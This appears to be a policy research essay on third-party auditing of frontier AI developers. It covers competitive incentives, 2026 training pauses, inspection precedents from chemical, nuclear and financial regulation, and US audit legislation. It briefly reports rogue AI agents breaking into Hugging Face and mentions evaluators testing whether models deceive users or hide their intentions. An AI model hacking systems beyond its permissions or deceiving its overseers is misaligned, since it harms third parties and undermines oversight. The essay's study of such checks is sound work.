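The payoffs are invented, and the result depends on them. If checking attracted customers or recruits who added more than 1 to a company's payoff, the company would check regardless of what its rival did. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this happens, saying that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told the companies they turned down, which then took more interest in the practice. This anecdote comes from an interested party, but it is plausible for cheap practices. It is less so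 for a wait that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written the logic of this game into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, published within days of the Financial Times story, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

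Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. If another developer passed or was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind likewise presented its measures as recommendations for the industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

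These clauses concern safeguards more than outside checks, but a developer could defend skipping a check in the same way. The clauses are partly reasonable, since a company that keeps its promises while everyone else breaks theirs may achieve little. But each company judges for itself whether its rival has kept its promises. If two companies have such clauses and one wrongly concludes that the other has dropped a safeguard, it may relax its own, which gives the other a real reason to do the same. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps because it gives others a chance to correct the mistake, though an evaluator who had seen both companies' safeguards could correct it better.

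### A third company outside the rule

If the rule does not bind a third company, C, then A and B check, C skips, and C wins some of their business. A and B each get 3 − L under the rule, where L is the amount each loses to C. Without the rule, each would get 2, so the rule still benefits them as long as L is less than 1.

How much a developer loses by waiting for an outside check depends on how long the check takes and how far behind its competitor is. A two-week check lets a competitor that trails by a week overtake the developer, while one that trails by six months stays behind, though customers may notice that the gap has narrowed.

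Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an American company released four models a year and stopped all development for two weeks to check each one, it would lose eight weeks a year, and a six-month (26-week) lead would last a little over three years. If the checks delayed only releases, Chinese companies would gain two weeks, and only once. Those that distil American models might not gain even that, because they would have to wait for the releases too.

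The China argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against checks that take weeks. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) thinks that making the risks very small would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should matter so little in comparison.

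American holdouts are a simpler problem, because one government can bind them all. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, thinks that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, and that setting this up would take little time. The companies might not resist much. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Agreeing in public is easy, but it is what one would expect from companies that prefer payoffs of 3 each to 2 each.

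### What two weeks is worth

METR measures progress by time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

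If horizons double every 3.6 months (about 110 days), they grow by a factor of 2^(14/110), or about 1.09, in two weeks. If a company made no progress in that time, a competitor that kept pace with the trend would gain about 9% on it.

| Delay | Growth in horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | 28 hours |
| 14 days | 9% | 29 hours |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 35 hours |
| 60 days | 46% | 39 hours |
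| 90 days | 76% | 48 hours |

Few customers would switch supplier because one model can handle a 29-hour task and another a 27-hour task, but with a 90-day delay the difference between models starts to look like a new generation.

The calculation probably overstates how much most checks would set a developer back, because it assumes that all progress stops. It may also overstate how fast models improve at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The 9% depends only on the rate of growth, so a constant gap would not change it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If so, two weeks of progress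 would amount to less than 9%.

Two other omissions have the opposite effect and make delay look less harmful than it is. Companies release models at intervals, so a company that is 14 days late may miss a large contract if a rival launches in that time. And if models speed up the research that produces their successors, a company that can't use its newest model also loses some of the later progress.

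Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what would happen if companies waited after training each new frontier model before using it for AI research. They estimate that a 14-day wait per model would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, using the same group's modelling, expects a 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The two analyses share most of their assumptions, so their rough agreement is only weak confirmation.

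### The delays of 2026

Developers accepted several delays in 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. Amodei also said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

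In June, by Parekh's account, the US government forced Anthropic to take its best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted OpenAI's too. Anthropic still took in $17 billion in the following quarter. It lost less than it might have because its main rival also faced restrictions, and a rule that binds all developers should limit losses in the same way.

On 30 November Anthropic went further. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the measures:

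- It postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which had already delayed some launches.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones.

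No incident prompted Anthropic to postpone the pretraining. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving from frontier development to safety work and the delay does not affect models already on sale.

Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the wait, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. The AI model being trained may still reach customers weeks late, so the commercial cost could be larger than the estimate suggests. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*,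 cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

Critics think a company in the lead loses little from such pauses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already argued in September that Anthropic was winning the race, that its proposals all benefited it, and that it could revise them if they got in its way. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each generation would delay it by 84 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

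Outsiders cannot answer that question from the essay, but an embedded evaluator with access to the company's computing records and training plans probably could. The transfer of more than 100 staff is harder to dismiss than the postponement, because those people would otherwise have been building the next model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan after the summer's pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

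If the critics are right that a six-week pause barely hurts a leading company, a two-week outside check should not ruin it either. A company that is behind may be less able to wait, particularly if it needs a launch to raise money. A delay whose timing the company chooses also differs from one that an evaluator could extend. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait on its own, but it wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. A company in the two-player game would behave in much the same way, accepting a short delay alone but a long one only if its rival had to accept it too.

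## How similar objections fared in other industries

Other industries have had similar worries about secrecy and cost. Chemical companies and the West German nuclear industry feared that inspectors would spy on them, drug companies feared for their trade secrets, and American listed companies complained about the price of audits. Only the drug companies avoided the checks they objected to, because the United States rejected the proposed inspections.

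### Inspectors in commercial chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the production and possession of chemical weapons. Its inspectors have to visit ordinary factories because most of the ingredients have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, turns into mustard agent in a single step.

According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, the chemical industry worried most about trade secrets. The inspection teams would include people from political adversaries and economic competitors. AI developers face a milder version of this problem, since their evaluators don't work for rival companies or hostile states.

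American chemical companies nevertheless supported the treaty. They no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose, and opposing a ban would have looked terrible. They also preferred to help write the rules rather than have them imposed. In 1991 the industry even asked negotiators to cover many more plants, which would have spread the burden more fairly between countries. The US government liked the idea at first, then helped to narrow it because it would have exposed sensitive military sites.

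Several governments held trial inspections during the negotiations. The Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, found that the trials produced much useful information for improving the treaty's text. The final rules gave most commercial plants two to five days' notice, limited visits to between one and four days, and allowed at most two routine inspections per site each year.

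The treaty also provides for "managed access", which lets the inspected side hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. If it does so in a challenge inspection, which another country demands because it suspects a violation, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way. It may cover equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors pick buildings at random to enter instead of entering all of them. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for listed chemicals. A company can then show that its plant contains no nerve agent without revealing a secret catalyst.

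An annex to the treaty sets rules for protecting confidential information, and it is as legally binding as the main articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Companies also have to do some of the work of protecting their information. In a handbook, the US Bureau of Industry and Security advises plants to identify their confidential business information when preparing for an inspection.

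The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and no well-known case has emerged of an inspector passing a company's secrets to a competitor. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company might not notice the theft and an investigation would probably be confidential. But the chemical industry has hosted routine inspections for almost three decades without any serious campaign to end them, which would be strange if it were losing valuable secrets through them. The Office of Technology Assessment's prediction that inspections "may only marginally increase the threat" of espionage, since a spy had many other ways to get secrets, looks about right.

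### The biological weapons protocol

The treaty that bans biological weapons dates from 1972 and has no inspectors. In 1995, countries began negotiating a protocol to add them. The draft included annual declarations by facilities that could make weapons, investigations of suspected violations, and visits to facilities that were not under suspicion. The American drug industry's trade association supported the declarations and investigations but opposed the visits because it thought they put confidential information at too much risk.

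Drug companies had a better argument against sampling than chemical companies did. If a company makes a drug with a specially developed microbe, a thief can grow a complete copy of the microbe from a few stolen cells. A sample from a chemical plant may reveal what the plant makes, but it doesn't reproduce the plant. In this respect, a model's weights are more like the microbe than the chemical sample.

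On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other countries that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. According to the Arms Control Association, he argued that it would do little to deter countries from seeking biological weapons and would not sufficiently protect US biodefence programmes. He also said its inspections could expose American companies' secrets while having "almost no chance" of finding anything useful in guilty facilities elsewhere. The rejection left both the negotiating group and that year's review conference without final declarations, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control.

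Mahley denied that the drug companies' lobbying had driven the decision, according to International Information Programs (2001), a US government news service. A government that had given in to lobbying would probably deny it, but other evidence supports his denial. The Defense Department and the CIA had biodefence research to hide. The Institute for Policy Studies' *A Costly US Mistake on Germ Weapons* reports that the chief US negotiator had admitted to Congress that some agencies' biological work could "raise ambiguities" about its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists argued that adequate safeguards for confidential information were available, and complained that the Clinton administration had made little effort to recruit industry leaders. Both organisations supported the protocol, so they had a reason to play down the secrecy problem.

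Commercial secrecy was probably not decisive. The same government had accepted foreign inspectors in chemical plants a few years earlier, and Mahley's complaint that the protocol would catch nobody would have applied even if every trade secret had been safe. But the industry contributed to that complaint, because its demands for managed access weakened the draft, which made American policymakers doubt that the inspections would work. A badly handled 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant, coordinated by the State Department, had also made companies warier.

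The same thing could happen with AI developers and evaluators. Each restriction on access may be reasonable, but together they can make an evaluation so uninformative that the developer can fairly call it a waste of time.

### What nuclear inspectors agreed not to see

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that civilian nuclear material was not going into bombs. West Germany had an advanced nuclear industry, and Hughes (1967) reported in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that politicians and scientists there feared industrial espionage by inspectors from Communist countries.

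Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought the strongest objections were really political and military. West Germans resented permanent second-class status and suspected a deal between the superpowers. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, similarly blamed "one basic unspoken consideration", reluctance to permanently give up access to nuclear weapons. Both men worked for a government that wanted West Germany to sign, so they may have been too quick to dismiss the stated reasons. Negotiators did take the espionage fear seriously and made substantial concessions to address it.

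The IAEA already worked under tight limits. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes rules from 1961 that required at least a week's notice of an ordinary inspection and let a government reject any inspector, choose the inspectors' routes and send its own officials with them. If a government kept rejecting inspectors, the agency's head could take the matter to the governing board.

A committee worked out the new treaty's inspection system in 82 sessions in 1970 and 1971. During routine inspections, inspectors would normally go only to agreed "strategic points", where they or their instruments could measure the nuclear material passing through. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat explain that a country could also have a commercially sensitive part of a plant treated as a "black-box", which inspectors would normally leave alone during routine inspections. If 100 kilograms of uranium went in and 99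 came out, the operator would have to account for the missing kilogram but would not have to show anyone the machinery.

Other limits capped the amount of inspection, minimized the information a country had to supply, and obliged the agency to protect commercial secrets. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* that these provisions had largely dispelled the industrial countries' fears of discrimination and harm to their nuclear industries. He had helped negotiate the deal and had reason to praise it, but he also represented the side that had complained.

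The negotiators did, however, reject Japan's proposal that the agency check only how a country ran its own system for controlling nuclear material, and not the system's findings. Fischer recounts that the United States, the Soviet Union and others insisted on independent measurements. An AI developer that lets an evaluator review its testing procedures but not test the model offers something close to what Japan wanted.

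The concessions took years to produce results. The treaty entered into force in 1970, but West Germany and four other members of the European nuclear community ratified it only in 1975, and their inspection agreement did not take effect until 1977.

Routine inspections also left a serious gap. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that Iraq had hidden a massive nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Routine inspections covered only material at places a country had declared, so their results could be correct there while the country built a bomb elsewhere. This is a national version of the "abstraction error" that Brundage and colleagues warn about in AI audits.

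West German industry was only partly to blame for the gap. Governments also wanted limits to protect their sovereignty, and the rules allowed special inspections outside the agreed points. But limits designed to protect honest companies also helped a government deceive inspectors. The IAEA has since relied more on information from outside its own inspections, and in 1997 its board approved a protocol that requires countries to report more and gives inspectors wider access.

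### Audits that cost more than anyone expected

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the objectors' best example. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. GAO, the congressional watchdog, explains that section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess the controls meant to keep its financial reports accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to report on that assessment.

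In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOx) would cost about $91,000 per company each year. Two years later a survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* also gives the companies' own earlier forecasts.

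| Average cost per company | Forecast, January 2004 | Forecast, July 2004 | Reported, March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | $0.61 million | $1.28 million | $1.34 million |
| Other outside costs, such as consultants and software | $0.73 million | $1.04 million | $1.72 million |
| Auditor's fee for the controls report | $0.59 million | $0.82 million | $1.30 million |
| Total | $1.94 million | $3.14 million | $4.36 million |

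The usual comparison between the SEC's $91,000 estimate and the survey figure of $4.36 million exaggerates the SEC's mistake. Lee points out in *About That $91,000* that the SEC's estimate covered only managers' paperwork under section 404(a). It left out the outside audit, travel, software and equipment. The survey also covered large companies, whose revenue averaged $5 billion according to iTnews' *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated*, while the SEC averaged across all the companies affected.

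Even so, the surveyed companies' staff costs alone were about 15 times the official figure. The SEC's acting chief accountant at the time later wrote in Compliance Week that "we didn't have a good handle" on the time and effort involved.

The companies' forecast of January 2004 was also too low, by a factor of 2.25, although they knew their own systems and had reason to complain about the cost. Perhaps nobody can accurately estimate the cost of a new kind of audit before doing one. If fees for AI audits overran by the same factor, the $450,000 AAL-1 audit in the earlier cost example would cost about $1 million, a tenth of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 million.

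Lee also points out that a 1977 law already required companies to maintain adequate accounting controls, and that section 404 only made them report on those controls. Some of the $4.36 million may therefore have paid for work that companies should have done years earlier. An AI developer's first audit could be expensive for the same reason if the company has to reconstruct records of release decisions that its own policy required it to keep.

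Regulators eventually accepted much of the complaint. *Fixing 404* (Grundfest, 2006) quotes the former chairman of the audit regulator as saying that "the first round of internal control audits cost too much." In 2007 the regulator replaced its auditing standard with one that told auditors to concentrate on the weaknesses most likely to cause serious errors. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the outside audit of internal controls, though their managers still had to assess those controls themselves. Scholars still disagree about whether section 404's benefits justify its costs.

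### Why some objections led to better rules

Managed access works when inspectors can answer their question without seeing the secret. A chemical test can show that every listed weapon ingredient is absent, and inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a closed room. In biology, the same microbe and equipment may be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors need to judge what a laboratory is for, and hiding the details often prevents them from doing so.

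AI raises both kinds of question. An evaluator can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests without learning how the developer trained it. Checking whether training taught the model to hide its intentions is more like the biological case, because the evidence is in the training method.

Agreement was also easier because the chemical companies did not make chemical weapons and expected inspectors to find none. Their secrecy concerns were therefore mostly sincere, and negotiators could address them by changing the rules. West German politicians and American biodefence agencies had other reasons to resist inspection, which no confidentiality annex could remove. An AI developer has more to fear from inspection than a chemical company did, since an honest evaluation might find a real problem in its main product.

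Outside pressure settled some cases that the design of inspections could not. According to Hughes, West German leaders knew that refusing to sign would damage their country's moral image. Fischer writes that most countries that bought American nuclear technology at first objected to IAEA inspectors because they preferred American inspectors, with whom they were on friendly terms. They eventually accepted IAEA inspectors, partly because they still needed American nuclear supplies. No other country had similar leverage over the United States in 2001.

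Complaints about cost are easier to resolve after checks begin, because regulators can see which work is wasteful. They can then drop that work or exempt small companies, as they did with Sarbanes-Oxley. A leaked trade secret can't be made secret again, so protections for secrets have to work from the start.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Someone who steals a chemical process still needs a factory, raw materials and people who can run it, whereas someone who steals an AI model needs only suitable computers, which they can rent. Small software files can be copied in seconds, and a rival that learns a training method may be able to use it by changing a program. AI developers therefore have less time than chemical companies to respond to a leak, and stronger grounds for restricting what evaluators can take away.

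Inspectors can also count physical things. In 1967 the IAEA sent ten inspectors to a plant in West Valley, New York, to follow ten tons of used reactor fuel through reprocessing. The material they could not account for was less than 0.3% of the total. Evaluators might be able to track AI chips in a similar way, but they cannot weigh a model, and a company can keep copies of it in several countries.

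A more basic difference is that AI evaluators have no agreed standard of safety to apply.

| What outsiders check | Standard they apply | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Lists of chemicals, with limits on quantities | An international agency, though a country can refuse individuals |
| Nuclear material | Declared quantities, compared with independent measurements | An international agency, though a country can refuse individuals |
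| Listed companies' financial controls | Published accounting and auditing standards | The company, from firms that a regulator oversees |
| Frontier AI | Mostly the developer's own claims and policies | Usually the developer |

A chemical inspector doesn't have to argue that an undeclared nerve agent matters, but AI evaluators have no comparable standard for judging their results. If they find that a model sometimes deceives its users, they have to decide how often is too often, and the developer can dispute the answer. It is also hard to say when they have seen enough, so either side can argue indefinitely about access. Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that the first AI audits will be inefficient, since even accountants, with decades of standards behind them, needed a few years to learn which controls were worth testing.

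AI also changes faster than anything in the other cases. Two inspections a year may be enough for a chemical plant whose equipment stays much the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Negotiators spent about two decades on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and AI rules that took as long would have to cover models very different from the ones that prompted them.

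## Why uptake has been slow since 2020

By late 2026, developers and their governments had tried nearly all of the ten mechanisms that Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020, but few had become routine. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Mechanism | How much it reveals | What exists in late 2026 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Much | METR works inside Anthropic, OpenAI has agreements with four assessors, and Illinois has made annual audits compulsory | A few companies |
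| Red team exercises | Some | Specialist firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs attack safeguards, and government institutes test some models before release | Wide |
| Bias and safety bounties | Some | OpenAI and Anthropic have offered rewards to outsiders who get round their safeguards | Several companies |
| Sharing of AI incidents | Some | State laws require reports of the gravest incidents, and companies disclose others if they choose | Partial |
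| Audit trails | Much | Companies keep logs, but outsiders see them only in individual engagements | Slight |
| Interpretability | Much | Research is active, but outsiders rarely see the internals of closed models | Mostly in-house |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Little | OpenMined has run trials on GPT-2 and Gemini | Pilots |
| Secure hardware | Little | Chip makers sell it, but evaluators have used it only in trials | Pilots |
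| High-precision compute measurement | Much | Laws set thresholds for training compute, but no outsider routinely measures it | Almost none |
| Computing support for academia | Little | Governments fund programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024 | Partial |

Much of the progress on auditing is recent. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any customer could get. A few had early access, rarely more than a few weeks before a launch. The survey's contributors knew of just one interview with a developer's staff in all the deeper engagements up to then. METR held about fifteen such interviews at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

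Companies' public reports often mentioned outside testing without naming the tester or explaining the method, and some analyses found that reporting had got worse over time. Brundage and colleagues think the need to withhold hazardous information justifies some of these gaps, but far from all of them.

Participation was voluntary and uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators. Google DeepMind used outside testers but usually didn't name them. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release.

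### California's SB 1047

In 2023 OpenAI openly favoured licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm.

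OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should set such rules. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them.

Opposition to the bill is poor evidence of what companies thought about audits, because most of the argument was about liability, the shutdown rule and the effect on developers who publish their models' weights. Later bills dropped the shutdown rule, so companies' responses to them are better evidence.

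### Audit duties in later laws

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which came out in June 2025 and supported third-party evaluations. On 9 July, Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, expanded a milder bill, SB 53. A release from his office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, says the amendments drew on that report. According to CSIS, a requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added to the bill that month but removed before the legislature passed it. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

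Much the same happened in New York. The first version of the state's RAISE Act required outside audits, but CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped before the governor signed the bill. Both laws now only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

| Measure | What it says about outside checks | Outcome |
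|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Annual audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation, if the developer can find qualified assessors | In effect for companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of whether the developer used outside evaluators | Law since 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same disclosure | Signed in December 2025 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | The same disclosure | Still a bill in June 2026 |
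| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Compulsory outside evaluation | Far from approval in June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Law since 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Law since 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a public register for auditors | Law since 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Annual audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | Before Congress |
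| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | Embedded evaluators whom the state assigns | Introduced in December 2026 |

In Europe, signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet the EU AI Act. Many developers signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies did not.

Illinois went furthest, with a law that ML Strategies, a consulting firm, describes as the first state requirement for annual third-party audits of frontier models. The law also sets rules on what auditors may see, how long records must be kept and what companies must publish, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the wording of the Illinois law.

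The other two states that acted in 2026 dealt with the supply of auditors. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California asked a state agency to bring interested groups together to write standards, and barred anyone not on a new state register from offering AI audits. Neither state required developers to hire an auditor. California's register need not be fully working until 1 January 2029, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

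### The federal bills of 2026

A September 2025 bill in Congress would have made developers submit models to Energy Department testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of non-compliance. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered a compulsory review after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, but the executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for early government access.

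Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with cosponsors from both parties, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

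The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of outside check:

- A "large" frontier developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its own published safety framework. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
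- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also face an assessment of whether its framework and practices were good enough. The Commerce Department would license the organisations that do this.

The thresholds remove most of the cost objection. In the earlier example, auditing two releases a year cost $1.7 million, or $5.1 million over three years. That is about 10% of the minimum revenue for a large developer but 0.5% of the minimum spending. Anthropic's sales in a single quarter are enough to meet the revenue test for a very large developer.

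The bill also treats secrecy as a problem to manage. It calls for a secure way to submit reports, protection for trade secrets, and procedures for justifying redactions. The bill's weak point is the standard assessors would apply. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether they do.

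The FRONTIER Act is some way from becoming law. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What the companies said and what they lobbied for

OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, later opposed SB 1047, and now gives qualified support to audits. Its June 2026 blueprint proposed that Congress write the main state laws, including Illinois's, into federal law and then stop states from making their own. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this "reverse federalism". On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. This was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News'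 *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

OpenAI probably gave up less by supporting a federal audit requirement than it would have in 2024. Illinois had already made audits compulsory, so without a federal requirement OpenAI would still have faced audits, along with a growing number of state laws, some of which might have been stricter.

Anthropic's statements and proposals also differed. In June 2026 Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had until then asked mainly for transparency. He wrote that nobody had known exactly what form the risks would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those of the US aviation regulator.

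Under the June proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model based on the results. Evaluators would belong to a government agency or be private organisations "authorized and inspected by the government".

Four months later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it requires outside evaluators, but under this draft they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

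The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

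To meet the threshold described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

Anthropic had some reason to fear a government with wide discretion. In June the administration had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, and Amodei had already asked in his essay for protection against political favouritism. That fear can explain why the draft relies on a court. It explains self-certification less well, although a hostile government could also misuse the power to license evaluators. The draft has stronger parts, as Hashim acknowledges, including its rules on company security.

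After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise the bill, a promise also reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill was a discussion draft, so it may not be what Anthropic would finally have accepted. But a company usually opens a negotiation with terms it would like, and the draft's terms on who checks the evaluators were much weaker than the ones Amodei had described in public. Reuters found a similar gap over editorial control of evaluators' reports.

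### What each explanation predicts

Developers could sincerely hold any of these objections without it being the reason for slow uptake. If one objection was decisive, its effect should be visible in which developers adopted which kinds of verification, and when.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and security | Mechanisms that reveal little spread first, and companies with similar secrets act alike | Red teaming and bounties spread first, and companies differed widely |
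| Cost | The richest companies lead | OpenAI and Anthropic did more than Google and Meta |
| Competition | Companies refuse to act alone but welcome rules that bind their rivals | Most opposed such rules until 2026 |
| No legal duty | Companies do little until a law requires it | True of most, but Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the law |
| No agreed standards | Outside checks spread where standards exist | Conventional security audits did |
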